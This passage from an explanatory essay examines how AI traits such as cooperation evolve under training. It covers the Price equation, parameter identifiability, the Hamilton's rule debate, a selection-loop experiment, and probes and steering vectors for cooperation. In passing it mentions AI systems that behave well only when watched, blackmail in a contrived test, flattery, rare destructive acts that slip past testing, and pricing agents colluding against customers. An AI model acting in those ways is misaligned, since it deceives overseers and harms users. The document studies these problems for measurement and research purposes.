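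This claim is more specific than the one in *Physics of RL*, where training continues until nothing changes, because it holds computing power fixed. Each additional environment then leaves fewer updates for the others, so local skills develop more slowly, while a tendency that all environments share still benefits from every update. More variety should therefore favour the shared tendency.

A decomposition and a prediction need different kinds of evidence. The sum over tasks in the flattery example, a much simpler decomposition, follows from calculus if the steps are small enough. Comparing it with a real run would test whether the steps were small enough and the terms were measured properly. The terms would then show which task had pushed flattery up, which could be very useful to a developer trying to remove the cause. The comparison wouldn't show what would happen with twice as many tasks,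 because $K$ and $\Delta$ could take any values for the new tasks. To test the prediction about variety, researchers would have to compare runs with the same computing power but different numbers of environments, and measure the trait in each run.

Even a complete theory of reinforcement learning would leave out traits that a network acquires in other ways. In supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes first, the network learns to imitate example answers, often written by another model. If a share $q$ of the examples show a trait, the gradient for our two-action learner is

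$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p(1-p)(q-p).$$

The trait settles at the teacher's frequency $q$ instead of taking over or dying out, and no reward is involved. In the Price equation this would be transmission. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report that deleting the examples that show a trait often works surprisingly poorly, although the formula suggests it as an easy remedy. They studied what they call hereditary traits in a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. For both, having a different teacher model write the answers to certain small sets of prompts removed the trait, but dropping those prompts did not.

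## Estimating the parameters from observed behaviour

Even where selection fairly describes how an AI system changes, a forecast still requires parameter values. The obvious way to estimate them is to fit the equation to a record of the system's behaviour, but whether this works depends on the equation as much as on the data.

Suppose researchers could measure $E$ in the Love Equation, $dE/dt = \beta(C-D)E$, continuously and without error, and found that it doubled every 10 days. $E$ grows exponentially at the rate $\beta(C-D)$, so $\beta(C-D)$ would be $\ln 2/10$, or about 0.069 per day. A $\beta$ of 1 with a gap of 0.069 between $C$ and $D$ would produce this curve, but so would a $\beta$ of 0.1 with a gap of 0.69.

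### What a perfect record can settle

*A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) defines a parameter as structurally identifiable if different values of it can never produce identical outputs, so perfect data on the observed variables would determine its value. In the Love Equation, the product $\beta(C-D)$ is identifiable, but $\beta$ and $C-D$ are not. Nor are $C$ and $D$ individually, since a gap of 0.69 could be 0.80 minus 0.11 or 0.70 minus 0.01. Observing $E$ for another ten years wouldn't help, because every combination of $\beta$, $C$ and $D$ that gives the same product would fit the new measurements equally well.

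Somebody who only wants to extrapolate $E$ under unchanged conditions can ignore this, because the product is all they need. But *Think before you fit* (2025) makes identifiability a precondition for using parameter estimates in decisions, and the Love Equation shows why:

| | $\beta = 1$, gap 0.069 | $\beta = 0.1$, gap 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| Present conditions | $E$ doubles in 10 days | $E$ doubles in 10 days |
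| $C$ rises by 0.1 | $E$ doubles in 4.1 days | $E$ doubles in 8.7 days |
| $D$ rises by 0.1 | $E$ halves in 23 days | $E$ doubles in 11.7 days |

No one could distinguish the two versions from a record of $E$ under present conditions, but a small increase in defection reverses the trend in one and barely slows it in the other.

*The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* meets the same difficulty in a replicator equation where each type's growth rate is a baseline rate times a survival factor. It lists three ways to separate such factors, all of which need information from outside the record. One is to fix a factor's scale by convention, for example by setting $\beta = 1$. This is harmless, but it only chooses the units of the gap, and two systems with different values of $\beta$ would then need different units.

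Another way is to find a change that affects only one factor. If extra training widened the gap by a known 0.1 and growth rose from 0.069 to 0.089 per day, $\beta$ would be 0.02/0.1, or 0.2, and the original gap would be about 0.35. The weak point is the assumption that training did not change $\beta$, since training that makes a system more cooperative could easily also change how strongly its empathy responds to cooperation.

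The remaining option is to measure $C$ and $D$ separately, for example by scoring a log of the system's actions. One such measurement gives a value for $\beta$ but doesn't test the equation, since some positive $\beta$ will fit any growth rate with the same sign as the gap. Testing the equation requires a second measurement. If a gap of 0.35 goes with growth of 0.07, a gap of 0.70 must go with growth of 0.14, and growth of 0.05 would mean that either the equation or the scoring was wrong.

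Models that track shares can also have parameters that the shares don't reveal. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the log-odds of cooperation fall at a rate equal to the cost $c$ of helping, whatever the benefit $b$. Even a perfect record of the shares therefore determines $c$ but gives no information about $b$. If the average payoff, $(b-c)x$, where $x$ is the share of cooperators, were also recorded, $b$ could be calculated, so whether a parameter is identifiable depends partly on what people measure.

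With assortment $r$, we can estimate only the combination $rb - c$ from the shares. Suppose the log-odds of cooperation rise by 0.5 per unit of time. An assortment of $r = 0.5$ with a benefit of $b = 3$ and a cost of $c = 1$ fits this, and so does $r = 0.1$ with $b = 15$ and $c = 1$. If a new marketplace for AI agents then reduced assortment by 0.1, the log-odds would still rise by 0.2 per unit of time in the first case but would fall by 1 in the second.

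Data on many populations can sometimes identify parameters that data on one cannot. *A nonparametric approach to practical identifiability of nonlinear mixed effects models* (2025) discusses populations that each grow at a rate $a + b$. Data on one population reveal only the sum. But if $a$ and $b$ vary independently across populations and both follow exponential distributions, the mean and variance of the growth rates reveal the averages of $a$ and $b$. For instance, a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.05 imply averages of 0.1 and 0.2, though not which one belongs to $a$. The extra information comes from the assumption about the distributions, so if that assumption is wrong, the averages are wrong too.

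### Noise and short records

Even a structurally identifiable parameter may not be practically identifiable, because real records are finite and noisy and may not be enough to estimate it precisely. Suppose $E$ doubles every 10 days, but each measurement has an independent error of about 10%. Eleven daily measurements, from day 0 to day 10, would give a 95% confidence interval for the growth rate of roughly 0.05 to 0.09 per day, which is a doubling time of 8 to 14 days. Three measurements, on days 0, 1 and 2, would give an interval of −0.07 to 0.21 per day, which is too wide to establish whether $E$ is growing.

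The shape of the curve is harder to establish than its slope. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026), which deals with the early stages of epidemics, compares the growth equation with a more flexible version,

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = rE^p,$$

where an exponent $p$ of 1 gives exponential growth and a smaller $p$ gives something slower. (The original has case counts in place of $E$.) Take $p = 1$ and $p = 0.5$, and choose $r$ in each case so that $E$ goes from 1 to 2 in 10 days. On day 5 the curves are at 1.41 and 1.46, a difference of about 3%, which measurements with an error of 10% would easily hide. By day 100 the exponential curve has reached 1,024 and the other one 26. Anyone who projects exponential growth from a single doubling is getting most of the forecast from the choice of equation.

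A profile likelihood is a fairly simple way to look for both problems. As *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model* (2018) explains, the modeller fixes one parameter at a series of values, refits all the others each time and plots how good each fit is. If the plot is flat, the parameter is structurally unidentifiable. If it has a best value but only a shallow curve around it, the parameter is practically unidentifiable, although how shallow is too shallow is a matter of judgement. For $\beta$ in the Love Equation, the plot would be flat over all positive values, because a change in the gap can always compensate. For $p$ after 10 days of noisy data, the curve would be shallow, and a longer record would sharpen it.

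The acts of defection by an AI system that people worry about most may be rare, which makes them easy to miss in testing. If a system does something seriously harmful in 1% of tasks, there is a 37% chance that a test of 100 tasks will include no such act ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). The estimate of $D$ would then be zero, and the system would look purely cooperative.

### What a defection weighs

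Suppose a log of an AI agent's work contains 80 cooperative acts and 5 defections. If each act counts as 1, the gap $C - D$ is positive. If a defection counts 16 times as much as a cooperative act, the gap is zero, and above that weight it is negative. A weight above 16 is plausible if the cooperative acts are polite answers and the defections are deleted databases. Neither the log nor the equation determines the weight, so the sign of $C - D$, which the rest of the analysis depends on, is partly a judgement about how bad the defections were.

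The estimate depends just as much on how one divides behaviour into acts. If the 80 cooperative acts were steps in four long tasks, and each of the 5 defections ruined a separate task, counting by task gives 4 cooperative tasks and 5 ruined ones. Small counts also make the estimate less certain, because an observed count of 5 is statistically compatible with an underlying average anywhere from about 1.6 to 11.7. With a weight of 10 per defection, $D$ could be anywhere from about 16 to 117, compared with a $C$ of 80.

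A different choice of units can change which option scores higher. In the Love Equation, it merely rescales the gap if $C$ and $D$ change by the same factor, since $\beta$ can absorb that factor. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* scores the persistence of institutions by $L/(1+F)$, where $L$ is the influence of the people an institution affects, between 0 and 1, and $F$ is an index of friction that expresses their stakes as multiples of some reference stake. An institution with $L = 0.8$ and $F = 1$ ties at 0.40 with one that has $L = 0.5$ and $F = 0.25$. Doubling the reference stake halves both values of $F$, and the first institution then scores 0.53 and the second 0.44. Halving the reference stake doubles both values, and the first then scores 0.27 and the second 0.33. The paper recommends choosing the reference before seeing the outcome, tying it to something concrete, and reporting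 how the results change under other defensible choices. The same safeguards would suit a score for cooperative AI.

A measure that correctly ranks systems by how much they care may still not support the claim that care grows exponentially. Suppose a judge rates an assistant's empathy in four successive months as 1, 2, 4 and 8. If only the order of these ratings is meaningful, they could be replaced by 1, 2, 3 and 4, which grow linearly, or by 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, which level off. When $E$ is known only up to rank order, we can say that it increased, but "exponential growth" has no meaning.

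Exponential growth in the Love Equation's sense needs a scale with equal steps and a true zero. If the zero is arbitrary, as it is for temperature in Celsius, we could add 10 to every rating. Monthly ratings of 1, 2, 4 and 8 would then become 11, 12, 14 and 18, which no longer double each month. The number of partners an agent helps per day and the amount of computing power it uses for other people's goals both have true zeros, so either could grow exponentially in the ordinary sense. But a modeller who uses one of them has to argue separately that it measures empathy, because an agent could help people in order to win their trust.

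### Hamilton's rule and terms fitted afterwards

Biologists have already argued at length about what it means to estimate the terms of Hamilton's rule, a short equation for cooperation under which help for relatives spreads if $rb > c$. In a 2010 *Nature* paper, Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and the entomologist E. O. Wilson questioned the value of inclusive fitness theory, which underlies the rule. The theory counts the effects of an individual's behaviour on its own reproduction and on that of its relatives, with the latter weighted by relatedness. Wilson had once been one of its main proponents (Woodford 2019, *Evaluating inclusive fitness*). A group of 137 biologists signed one of the critical replies to the paper.

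Both sides accepted that relatedness can influence how social behaviour evolves. According to Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, they disagreed mainly about what Hamilton's framework explains, and much of that disagreement concerned the meaning of $b$ and $c$. One can define them as the actual effects of an act, which means comparing what happens with what would have happened without it. Alternatively, one can take a population whose offspring numbers are already known and fit a straight-line formula to them:

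$$w = w_0 - cp + bq + \text{error}.$$

Here $w$ is an individual's number of offspring, $p$ is 1 if it cooperates and 0 if it doesn't, $q$ is the same for its partner, and $w_0$ is a constant. The standard fitting method, least squares, makes the errors uncorrelated with $p$. The covariance between offspring and cooperation is therefore

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,p) = -c\,\mathrm{Var}(p) + b\,\mathrm{Cov}(q,p) = (rb - c)\,\mathrm{Var}(p), \qquad r = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,q)}{\mathrm{Var}(p)}.$$

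By the Price equation, selection increases cooperation exactly when this covariance is positive. So $rb$ exceeds $c$ if and only if selection has favoured cooperation. The derivation uses no facts about the organisms, so it works for any population in which $r$, $b$ and $c$ can be calculated.

A rule that always holds in this way can't forecast anything, because its terms are calculated from the outcome. The Stag Hunt from earlier illustrates the problem. Cooperators get 4 from each other and −1 from defectors, while defectors get 3 from cooperators and 0 from each other. In the notation above, the payoff is $-p + 3q + 2pq$. If players meet at random, $r$ is zero, and fitting the straight-line formula in a population with a share $x$ of cooperators gives a cost of $c = 1 - 2x$. The cost is 0.5 at 25% cooperators and −0.5 at 75%. Hamilton's rule, which here reduces to $0 > c$, is correct both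 times. But a researcher who measured the cost at 25% and applied it to a population with 75% would predict that cooperation declines there, when it actually spreads.

*The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) shows that every statistical model with a constant and a linear term for the trait produces its own version of the rule, and that every version gets the direction of selection right. In one of the paper's simulated examples, offspring numbers depend only on the square of a trait. A straight-line fit gives a linear effect of 0.98, although the true linear coefficient is zero, and the corresponding Price-like equation still balances exactly. Correctness is therefore no reason to prefer one version over another. Van Veelen's criterion is that quantities treated as constants in the rule should stay constant when the composition of the population changes.

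For the Stag Hunt, this means adding a term for when both players cooperate. The three coefficients are then −1, 3 and 2 in every population. With random pairing, the rule becomes $2x > 1$, which is the 50% threshold found earlier. Someone could estimate these coefficients in a population with 25% cooperators and correctly forecast what happens at 75%.

The confusion affected field studies in biology, which would estimate $r$, $b$ and $c$ for an existing behaviour, usually by regression, and then check whether Hamilton's rule held. In reply to a reviewer, van Veelen writes that all 12 studies in a 2014 review of such tests rested on the misguided idea that the regression version could fail. He thinks researchers should instead ask how fitness depends on behaviour, and therefore which version of the rule applies to which species.

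Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, welcomes the extra realism but points out that the new version doesn't predict the outcome of selection either, because it needs the outcome as an input. That is true within any single generation, but constant coefficients have the advantage that they can be applied to a generation not used in the fitting, which gives a prediction that could prove false.

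*Can Hamilton’s rule be violated?* (2018) explains that Hamilton's rule can fail when costs and benefits are defined by comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The rule can therefore be tested, and *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (2011) reports a test with evolving robots. The original 1964 rule accurately predicted when altruism would evolve, even though strong selection and interactions between the robots' genes broke its usual assumptions. However, costs and benefits were still additive, so the robots weren't playing anything like a Stag Hunt.

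### What an identity is still good for

Birch concedes nearly all of the critics' points about prediction. He compares the regression version of the rule to the statement that a candidate wins a US presidential election if and only if they win more than 269 electoral college votes. Breaking the total down by state describes the result in more detail but doesn't predict it. He still argues that the rule is useful as an "organizing framework" for sorting causal explanations. If a behaviour spreads even though it reduces its bearer's reproduction, the explanation has to include either something that makes helpers more likely to meet each other or a process other than selection, such as mutation or chance.

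This seems a fair defence, and it carries over to AI. If cooperative AI agents became more common even though cooperation lowered their payoffs, an investigator would look for a source of assortment, or for a developer who had retrained all the agents. The investigator can use the framework to work out which kinds of cause to look for, but not which of them is present or whether the trend will continue.

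The fitted terms can also mislead about causes. Birch discusses a "hanger-on" trait whose bearers seek out successful individuals. Successful individuals are then more likely to have hangers-on as partners, so the fitted benefit is positive even though the hangers-on contribute nothing. Similarly, if the most profitable companies were also the most cautious and preferred cooperative AI agents, the agents could appear to increase profits even if they had no effect on them.

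The Price equation has no causal content by itself, but *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (Iacovacci, 2026) works out when part of it measures a cause. The paper treats each mutation as a natural experiment in which the parent is the control and the mutant offspring has received the treatment. Among other things, this requires that mutations arise regardless of whether they will be useful, and that one individual's fitness doesn't depend on the others. AI development meets neither requirement very well, because engineers make changes they expect to help and a product's success depends on its competitors. Randomly assigning customers to agents that differ only in how cooperative they are would fix the first problem, but the agents could still affect each other's success.

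Biologists still disagree about Hamilton's theory, which Wild and West (2026) defend in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* against a newer proposal to replace it. Even they say that they assume a causal link between behaviour and reproduction, and use regression to describe that link, not to infer it.

The Love Equation can turn into an identity in the same way. For any smooth history of a positive quantity $E$, one can define the gap afterwards as

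$$C - D = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\frac{d\ln E}{dt},$$

and the equation will fit perfectly. This is what happens when someone looks at a civilization that collapsed and concludes that its $D$ must have been larger than its $C$. To get a prediction, they would have to decide in advance how to score cooperation and defection, estimate $\beta$ from some cases, and then forecast others.

### A forecast that could have failed

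A small 2026 experiment in value dynamics, the study of how a model's values change when it helps to produce or select its own training data, followed roughly this procedure. The experimenter fine-tuned two open language models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to favour either risky gambles or insecure code. The models then went through repeated rounds of selection. In each round, a model wrote six answers to every prompt, a judge compared each answer with an alternative and kept the two that fared best, and the model trained on those. The experimenter then measured the value again with separate prompts. For gambling, the value was the share of answers that chose the risky option. For code, it was a rating from 0 to 1 of how insecure the model's answers were to three questions about coding habits, given by the original model before any fine-tuning.

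The forecast uses two quantities. Spread, $\sigma$, is the standard deviation of the value among the six answers. Agreement, $\rho$, is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value. The predicted difference between the kept answers and all six is their product:

$$\bar z_{\text{kept}} - \bar z_{\text{all}} \approx \rho\,\sigma.$$

If the six answers average 0.50 with a spread of 0.3, a judge with an agreement of 0.5 should keep answers that average 0.65. If all six answers have the same value, the spread is zero and the judge's selection cannot change the average.

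This formula works without a constant partly by luck. For scores with a bell-shaped distribution, the best two of six average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, which is close enough to 1 to ignore. If the judge kept only the best answer, the formula would need a factor of about 1.27, so the constant depends on how many answers the judge keeps. In the experiment, the product explained 80% of the variation in the actual differences over 367 rounds.

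The difference between the average of the kept answers and the average of all six corresponds to the selection term of the Price equation. To predict the next round, the experimenter assumed that the model's new value would equal the average of the kept answers, which sets the transmission term to zero. Because the Price equation is an identity, applying it afterwards would have assigned any discrepancy to the transmission term. The experimenter's forecast instead counted the discrepancy as an error, because the new value was measured afresh on other prompts. The average error over 340 rounds was 0.081, compared with 0.128 for a forecast of no change.

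Forecasts of where whole runs would end, made from first-round measurements alone, had an average error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1. Assuming no change gave an average error of 0.431, which is how far the value moved on average in these runs, so that baseline is easy to beat. A rule that moves the value all the way to whichever end of the scale the judge prefers would be a tougher comparison. Still, 0.118 is small relative to the movement, and the error grew only modestly, from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead.

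The experimenter also added random noise to the forecasts, sized to match the errors in the data. Ranges that should have contained 80% of the final values contained 89%, so they were slightly too wide, which is safer than being too narrow.

Spread and agreement enter the forecast only as a product, just as $\beta$ and $C - D$ do in the Love Equation, but the experimenter could measure them separately before training and could also change them separately. In one run, the answers had become nearly identical and the value was stuck. Mixing in answers from the original model restored the spread, and the value started to move in the direction the judge favoured. In another run, after the value had climbed almost to the top of the scale, the experimenter replaced the judge with one that always preferred less risk. Agreement became −1 and the value came back down. Each intervention was tried only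 once, so the results are encouraging but not conclusive.

Some forecasts failed because agreement didn't stay constant. A judge's preferences can correlate with risk much more in one set of answers than in another, and training keeps changing the set. In one group of runs that differed only in their random numbers, this drift raised some values and lowered others. Holding agreement at its first-round level makes such a split impossible to predict. Agreement therefore shares some of the weakness of the fitted cost in the Stag Hunt, which also changed with the population. A better model would need an equation for agreement itself.

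The experiment covered only short loops, two small models and two values, and it trained the models only to imitate a few selected answers. Reinforcement learning on a large model might give different results with the same spread and agreement. For insecure code, the experiment measured what the models said about their coding habits, which may differ from the code they write. Neither value was cooperation. The experimenter suggests using repeated games to test whether such loops favour cooperation or defection. Anyone who ran them would first have to decide how many kept promises make up for a broken one.

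## Tying a parameter to something inside the network

Counting kept and broken promises uses only a system's behavior. Researchers who have a copy of a language model can also record its activations, the numbers each layer computes while turning a prompt into an answer, and change them as the model runs. If the $C$ in the Love Equation corresponded to something in the activations, developers could measure it separately from $\beta$, which they can't do from a record of $E$ alone. They might also detect a lack of cooperation in a system that behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching.

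Some parameters have no reason to appear inside the network. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the benefit and cost of helping are part of the rules of the game, and in reinforcement learning a grader outside the network assigns the payoffs. A network may contain an estimate of a payoff, but the estimate can be wrong. Better candidates are tendencies of the system itself, such as how readily it cooperates or, in Roemmele's version, how much it cares.

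Anyone who claims that such a symbol stands for something in a network should be able to provide:

1. a definition of cooperation that settles which acts count;
2. a readout from the activations that beats suitable controls;
3. an intervention on what the readout measures that changes cooperative behaviour;
4. evidence that the readout means the same in other games, under other prompts and at other points in training;
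5. measured values that change as the equation predicts.

### Deciding which acts count

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) sorts six economic games into two groups. In cooperation games, a player gives up some of its own points to benefit others. In the Dictator Game, for example, one player decides how much of a sum to pass to a partner who has no say. In punishment games, players can give up points to penalize someone who has violated a cooperative norm. One example is the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing.

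When a player rejects an unfair offer, both players lose money. If cooperating means giving something up so that someone else benefits, rejecting the offer isn't cooperation. Yet in Chassang's farming game, such refusals kept selfish farms from spreading. One modeller could reasonably count refusals towards $D$ and another towards $C$, and the two could get gaps of opposite sign from the same log.

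The Stag Hunt raises a different problem, because cooperating with a cooperator also gives a player the highest payoff. A definition of cooperation that requires a sacrifice excludes this choice, while one that requires only a benefit to the partner includes it. The definition also has to specify who should benefit, since two pricing agents that keep prices high together help each other at their customers' expense.

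A modeller should settle all this before looking at any activations. Otherwise they may be tempted to define cooperation as whatever the readout turns out to track.

### Reading cooperation from activations

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Suppose people have labelled 1,000 replies from an AI agent as cooperative or uncooperative. For each reply, we record the activations at one layer as a list of numbers, $h$. We then search for weights $w$ and a constant $a$ that make the score $w \cdot h + a$ positive for cooperative replies and negative for the others. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a reply lies along it. Finally, we test the probe on new replies.

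A probe can pass that test by tracking something else, such as polite wording. If 90% of the cooperative replies are polite and only 10% of the uncooperative ones are, a probe that detects only politeness is right 90% of the time. A test set with equal numbers of polite offers, polite refusals, curt offers and curt refusals would reveal the mistake, because the probe's accuracy would drop to 50%, whereas it would stay near 90% on more replies from the same source.

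Probes for harmful requests have failed in this way. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained such probes on several open models and got more than 98% accuracy on requests from the same datasets. But a method that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%. They then made the harmful requests harmless but kept their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of these requests as harmful. Accuracy largely recovered when the researchers reworded the harmless requests in other sentence patterns.

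*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports a similar failure in probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested. A standard probe classified 94.5% of prompts typical of real use as tests when they were formatted like a benchmark. Training a probe on examples in which format and context varied independently cut the error to 7.2%. The same method should work for separating politeness from cooperation, but it only removes confusions that someone has already identified.

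A probe can also learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a way to check for this. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model, to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. They compared this with a control task, in which each word has a fixed, randomly chosen label. Nothing in ELMo's training would have taught it these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorizing them.

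| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| With a hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The more flexible probe did only 0.1 points better on the real labels but could memorize almost any labels, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the network. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) supports the use of controls but objects to this control task. A real word like "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, while its random label never changes, so the task rewards memorization alone. For cooperation, one could assign random labels to partners' names as a comparable control and check how easily the probe learns them.

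A probe's perfect accuracy can also mean very little. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3-8B to identify how the opponent had played in earlier rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The probe was right every time at every layer, but they point out that the two kinds of history were trivially easy to separate because the opponent had made the same move throughout each one. They couldn't train a probe for the model's own choice, because the model favoured defection on all 100 prompts.

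### Changing the activations

Activations can contain information that plays no part in a decision. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, list three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and the representation must be capable of being wrong. A probe can test whether the information is present, but showing that the system uses it requires an intervention.

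The simplest intervention is steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers $v$ to the activations $h$ while the model writes its answer:

$$h' = h + \beta v.$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the push, and a negative value reverses its direction. It is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the Love Equation.

Persona vectors are steering directions for character traits. Chen and colleagues used them in 2025 for traits such as flattery and hallucination, and Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, applied the method to altruism in the open model Qwen 2.5-7B. They started with 50 moral dilemmas on subjects such as charitable giving and helping coworkers. The model answered each dilemma under five instructions that encouraged altruism and five that discouraged it. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated every answer for altruism from 0 to 100. Sun and Zhang kept the pairs in which the altruistic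 answer scored at least 50 and the other one less than 50, and computed

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(P_i - N_i),$$

where $P_i$ and $N_i$ are the average activations for the altruistic and the non-altruistic answer in pair $i$, and $n$ is the number of pairs. Subtraction cancels whatever the two answers share, such as the subject of the dilemma. It doesn't cancel things that regularly accompany altruistic answers, such as a warmer tone, so this method can go wrong in the same way as a probe.

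Sun and Zhang then steered the model at layer 20 of 28 in six economic games. In the Dictator Game, it gave away \$15 out of \$100 on average without steering and up to \$55 at $\beta = 3$. Steering away from altruism worked much less well. The model became slightly more selfish down to $\beta = -2$, but with stronger negative steering it offered more money again in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may have its own direction instead of being the opposite of altruism. Very strong steering in either direction made the answers less coherent, and some switched between English and Chinese.

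The model's text and actions sometimes diverged. In one game, it had previously cost its partner \$100 and could now pay compensation. Raising $\beta$ from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism rating of its text but increased the payment by only half. With a forgiveness vector, text and actions moved in opposite directions in some games. In a game about trusting a partner who had betrayed it before, the steered model wrote more about rebuilding confidence but sent the partner less money. Researchers would therefore conclude that steering had increased or decreased forgiveness depending on whether they scored the text or the payments.

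In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues used stricter controls on Llama-3.1-8B. They compared Dictator Game prompts that differed in a single word, "generous" or "selfish". They analysed the difference with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They picked the 2,048 features most strongly and consistently associated with the difference. While the model processed the generous prompt, they replaced the values of some of these features with the values from the selfish prompt. Replacing the features that were most active on multistep reasoning tasks lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. As a control, they replaced an equal number of features chosen at random from the less distinctive part of the list, which lowered giving by 0.6 points. The control is demanding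 because those features also differed between the prompts.

Zhang and colleagues also combined the features into a steering vector and tested it unchanged in other games. In the Trust Game, where an investor sends money to a partner who may return some of it, the vector raised the model's average investment from 16.4% of its money to 43.2%. Reversing the vector lowered the investment to 2.8%. As a placebo test, the researchers gave the model three short numerical puzzles unrelated to sharing, and steering hardly changed the answers. This is a small test, but it suggests that the vector doesn't just increase whatever number the model writes.

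In the Ultimatum Game, the vector raised both the model's offers and the lowest offer it would accept. Demanding more for oneself doesn't fit the definition of altruism, so "preference for equal splits" is a better name for the vector.

The comparison used to make a vector also matters. The Llama model gave away 49.1% when the prompt called it generous, 22.1% when the prompt called it selfish, and 46.4% when the prompt used neither word, so nine tenths of the difference between the generous and selfish prompts comes from the word "selfish". Sun and Zhang's model behaved by default much as it did under selfish instructions, so the difference there comes mostly from the altruistic instructions. The two vectors may therefore capture quite different things, even though both are named after altruism.

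### Keeping the same meaning

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a direction in Llama-3-8B's activations for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. At one layer, they set the activations' component along this direction to each of 20 values. The model's probability of cooperating increased with every step, from 0% to 92.5%, while its text stayed fluent. In a related steering test, three random directions had only erratic effects.

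They also had two copies of the same model play 50-round games with each other, and varied how the prompt described the game. The table gives the share of rounds in which one of the two copies cooperated.

| Description of the game | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the Prisoner's Dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral description | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
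| Neutral description, rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Fully disguised, with actions called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The strategic structure is the same in every row. The three larger models nearly always cooperated when the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", but cooperated about half the time or less when the actions had neutral names. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also tried 48 randomly generated games with neutral names, six of them social dilemmas. With answers sampled in the usual way, the three larger models cooperated at most 39% of the time on any of the six. Llama-3-8B cooperated 95% of the time on one dilemma, 31% on another, and hardly ever on the other four.

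Inside Llama-3-8B, the later layers shifted the model strongly towards "Cooperate", and the final layer partly reversed this. The pattern appeared whenever the prompt contained the two usual action names and disappeared in the disguised version. It stayed the same when the neutral description raised cooperation from 2% to 51%, so it didn't predict the increase. The internal measurements used a slightly different prompt format, which may explain some of the mismatch.

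In a Stag Hunt, two hunters can go for a stag together or each settle for a hare. The same push along this direction that increased cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma made the model choose the hare, the uncooperative option, more often. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos treat this effect as partial transfer and as evidence that the direction doesn't merely encode the word "Defect". That seems right, but a cooperation direction should have made the model choose the stag more often.

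The direction was also hard to find again. Three new sets of prompts gave nearly identical directions, but all three were almost perpendicular to the original. Even at the strongest setting, fixing the component along the new direction raised cooperation from a baseline of 39% to no more than 51%. Another team following the same method could therefore end up with a vector that has little effect on the decision.

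There is even less evidence about training. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos compared only two points, the model and its base version from before it was trained to follow instructions, and concluded that the internal push towards cooperation was already present in the base version. Tracking $C$ throughout a training run would require checking at each saved version that the direction still controls cooperation, because training could move the relevant information elsewhere and make the old readout meaningless.

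Directions for other concepts aren't necessarily more stable. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that the directions separating true from false statements change with the instructions in the prompt. When the prompt had no instructions, a probe trained on one arithmetic task did very well on factual statements, while a probe trained on another arithmetic task did poorly.

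In a hypothetical example, researchers define cooperation as players giving up some of their own payoff to benefit others. They then find a direction in an AI agent that raises cooperation from 40% to 70% in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, while random directions of the same length have no effect. Next they try a Public Goods Game, where players can contribute to a pot that grows and is shared among everyone. Contributing also counts as cooperation under their definition, but the agent contributes 40% of the time with or without steering.

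The fourth requirement fails here because the direction doesn't mean the same thing in both games. The direction might control how the agent responds to the word "Cooperate", or what the agent expects its partner to do next. In the Love Equation, $C$ and $D$ are the frequencies of cooperation and defection. Steering raises $C - D$ from −0.2 to 0.4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so $E$ starts to grow. In the Public Goods Game, the same steering leaves $C - D$ at −0.2, so $E$ keeps shrinking.

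Before drawing this conclusion, the researchers should check that the second game could have shown an effect. Going from 40% to 70% multiplies the odds of cooperating by 3.5. If the agent had already contributed 98% of the time in the second game, the same factor would have raised that to only 99.4%, a change that could easily go undetected in a few hundred rounds. The researchers could also rename their variable "cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma". That name would be accurate, but anyone using the result to argue about how AI will treat people would then have to explain separately why this game matters.

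### Changing as the equation predicts

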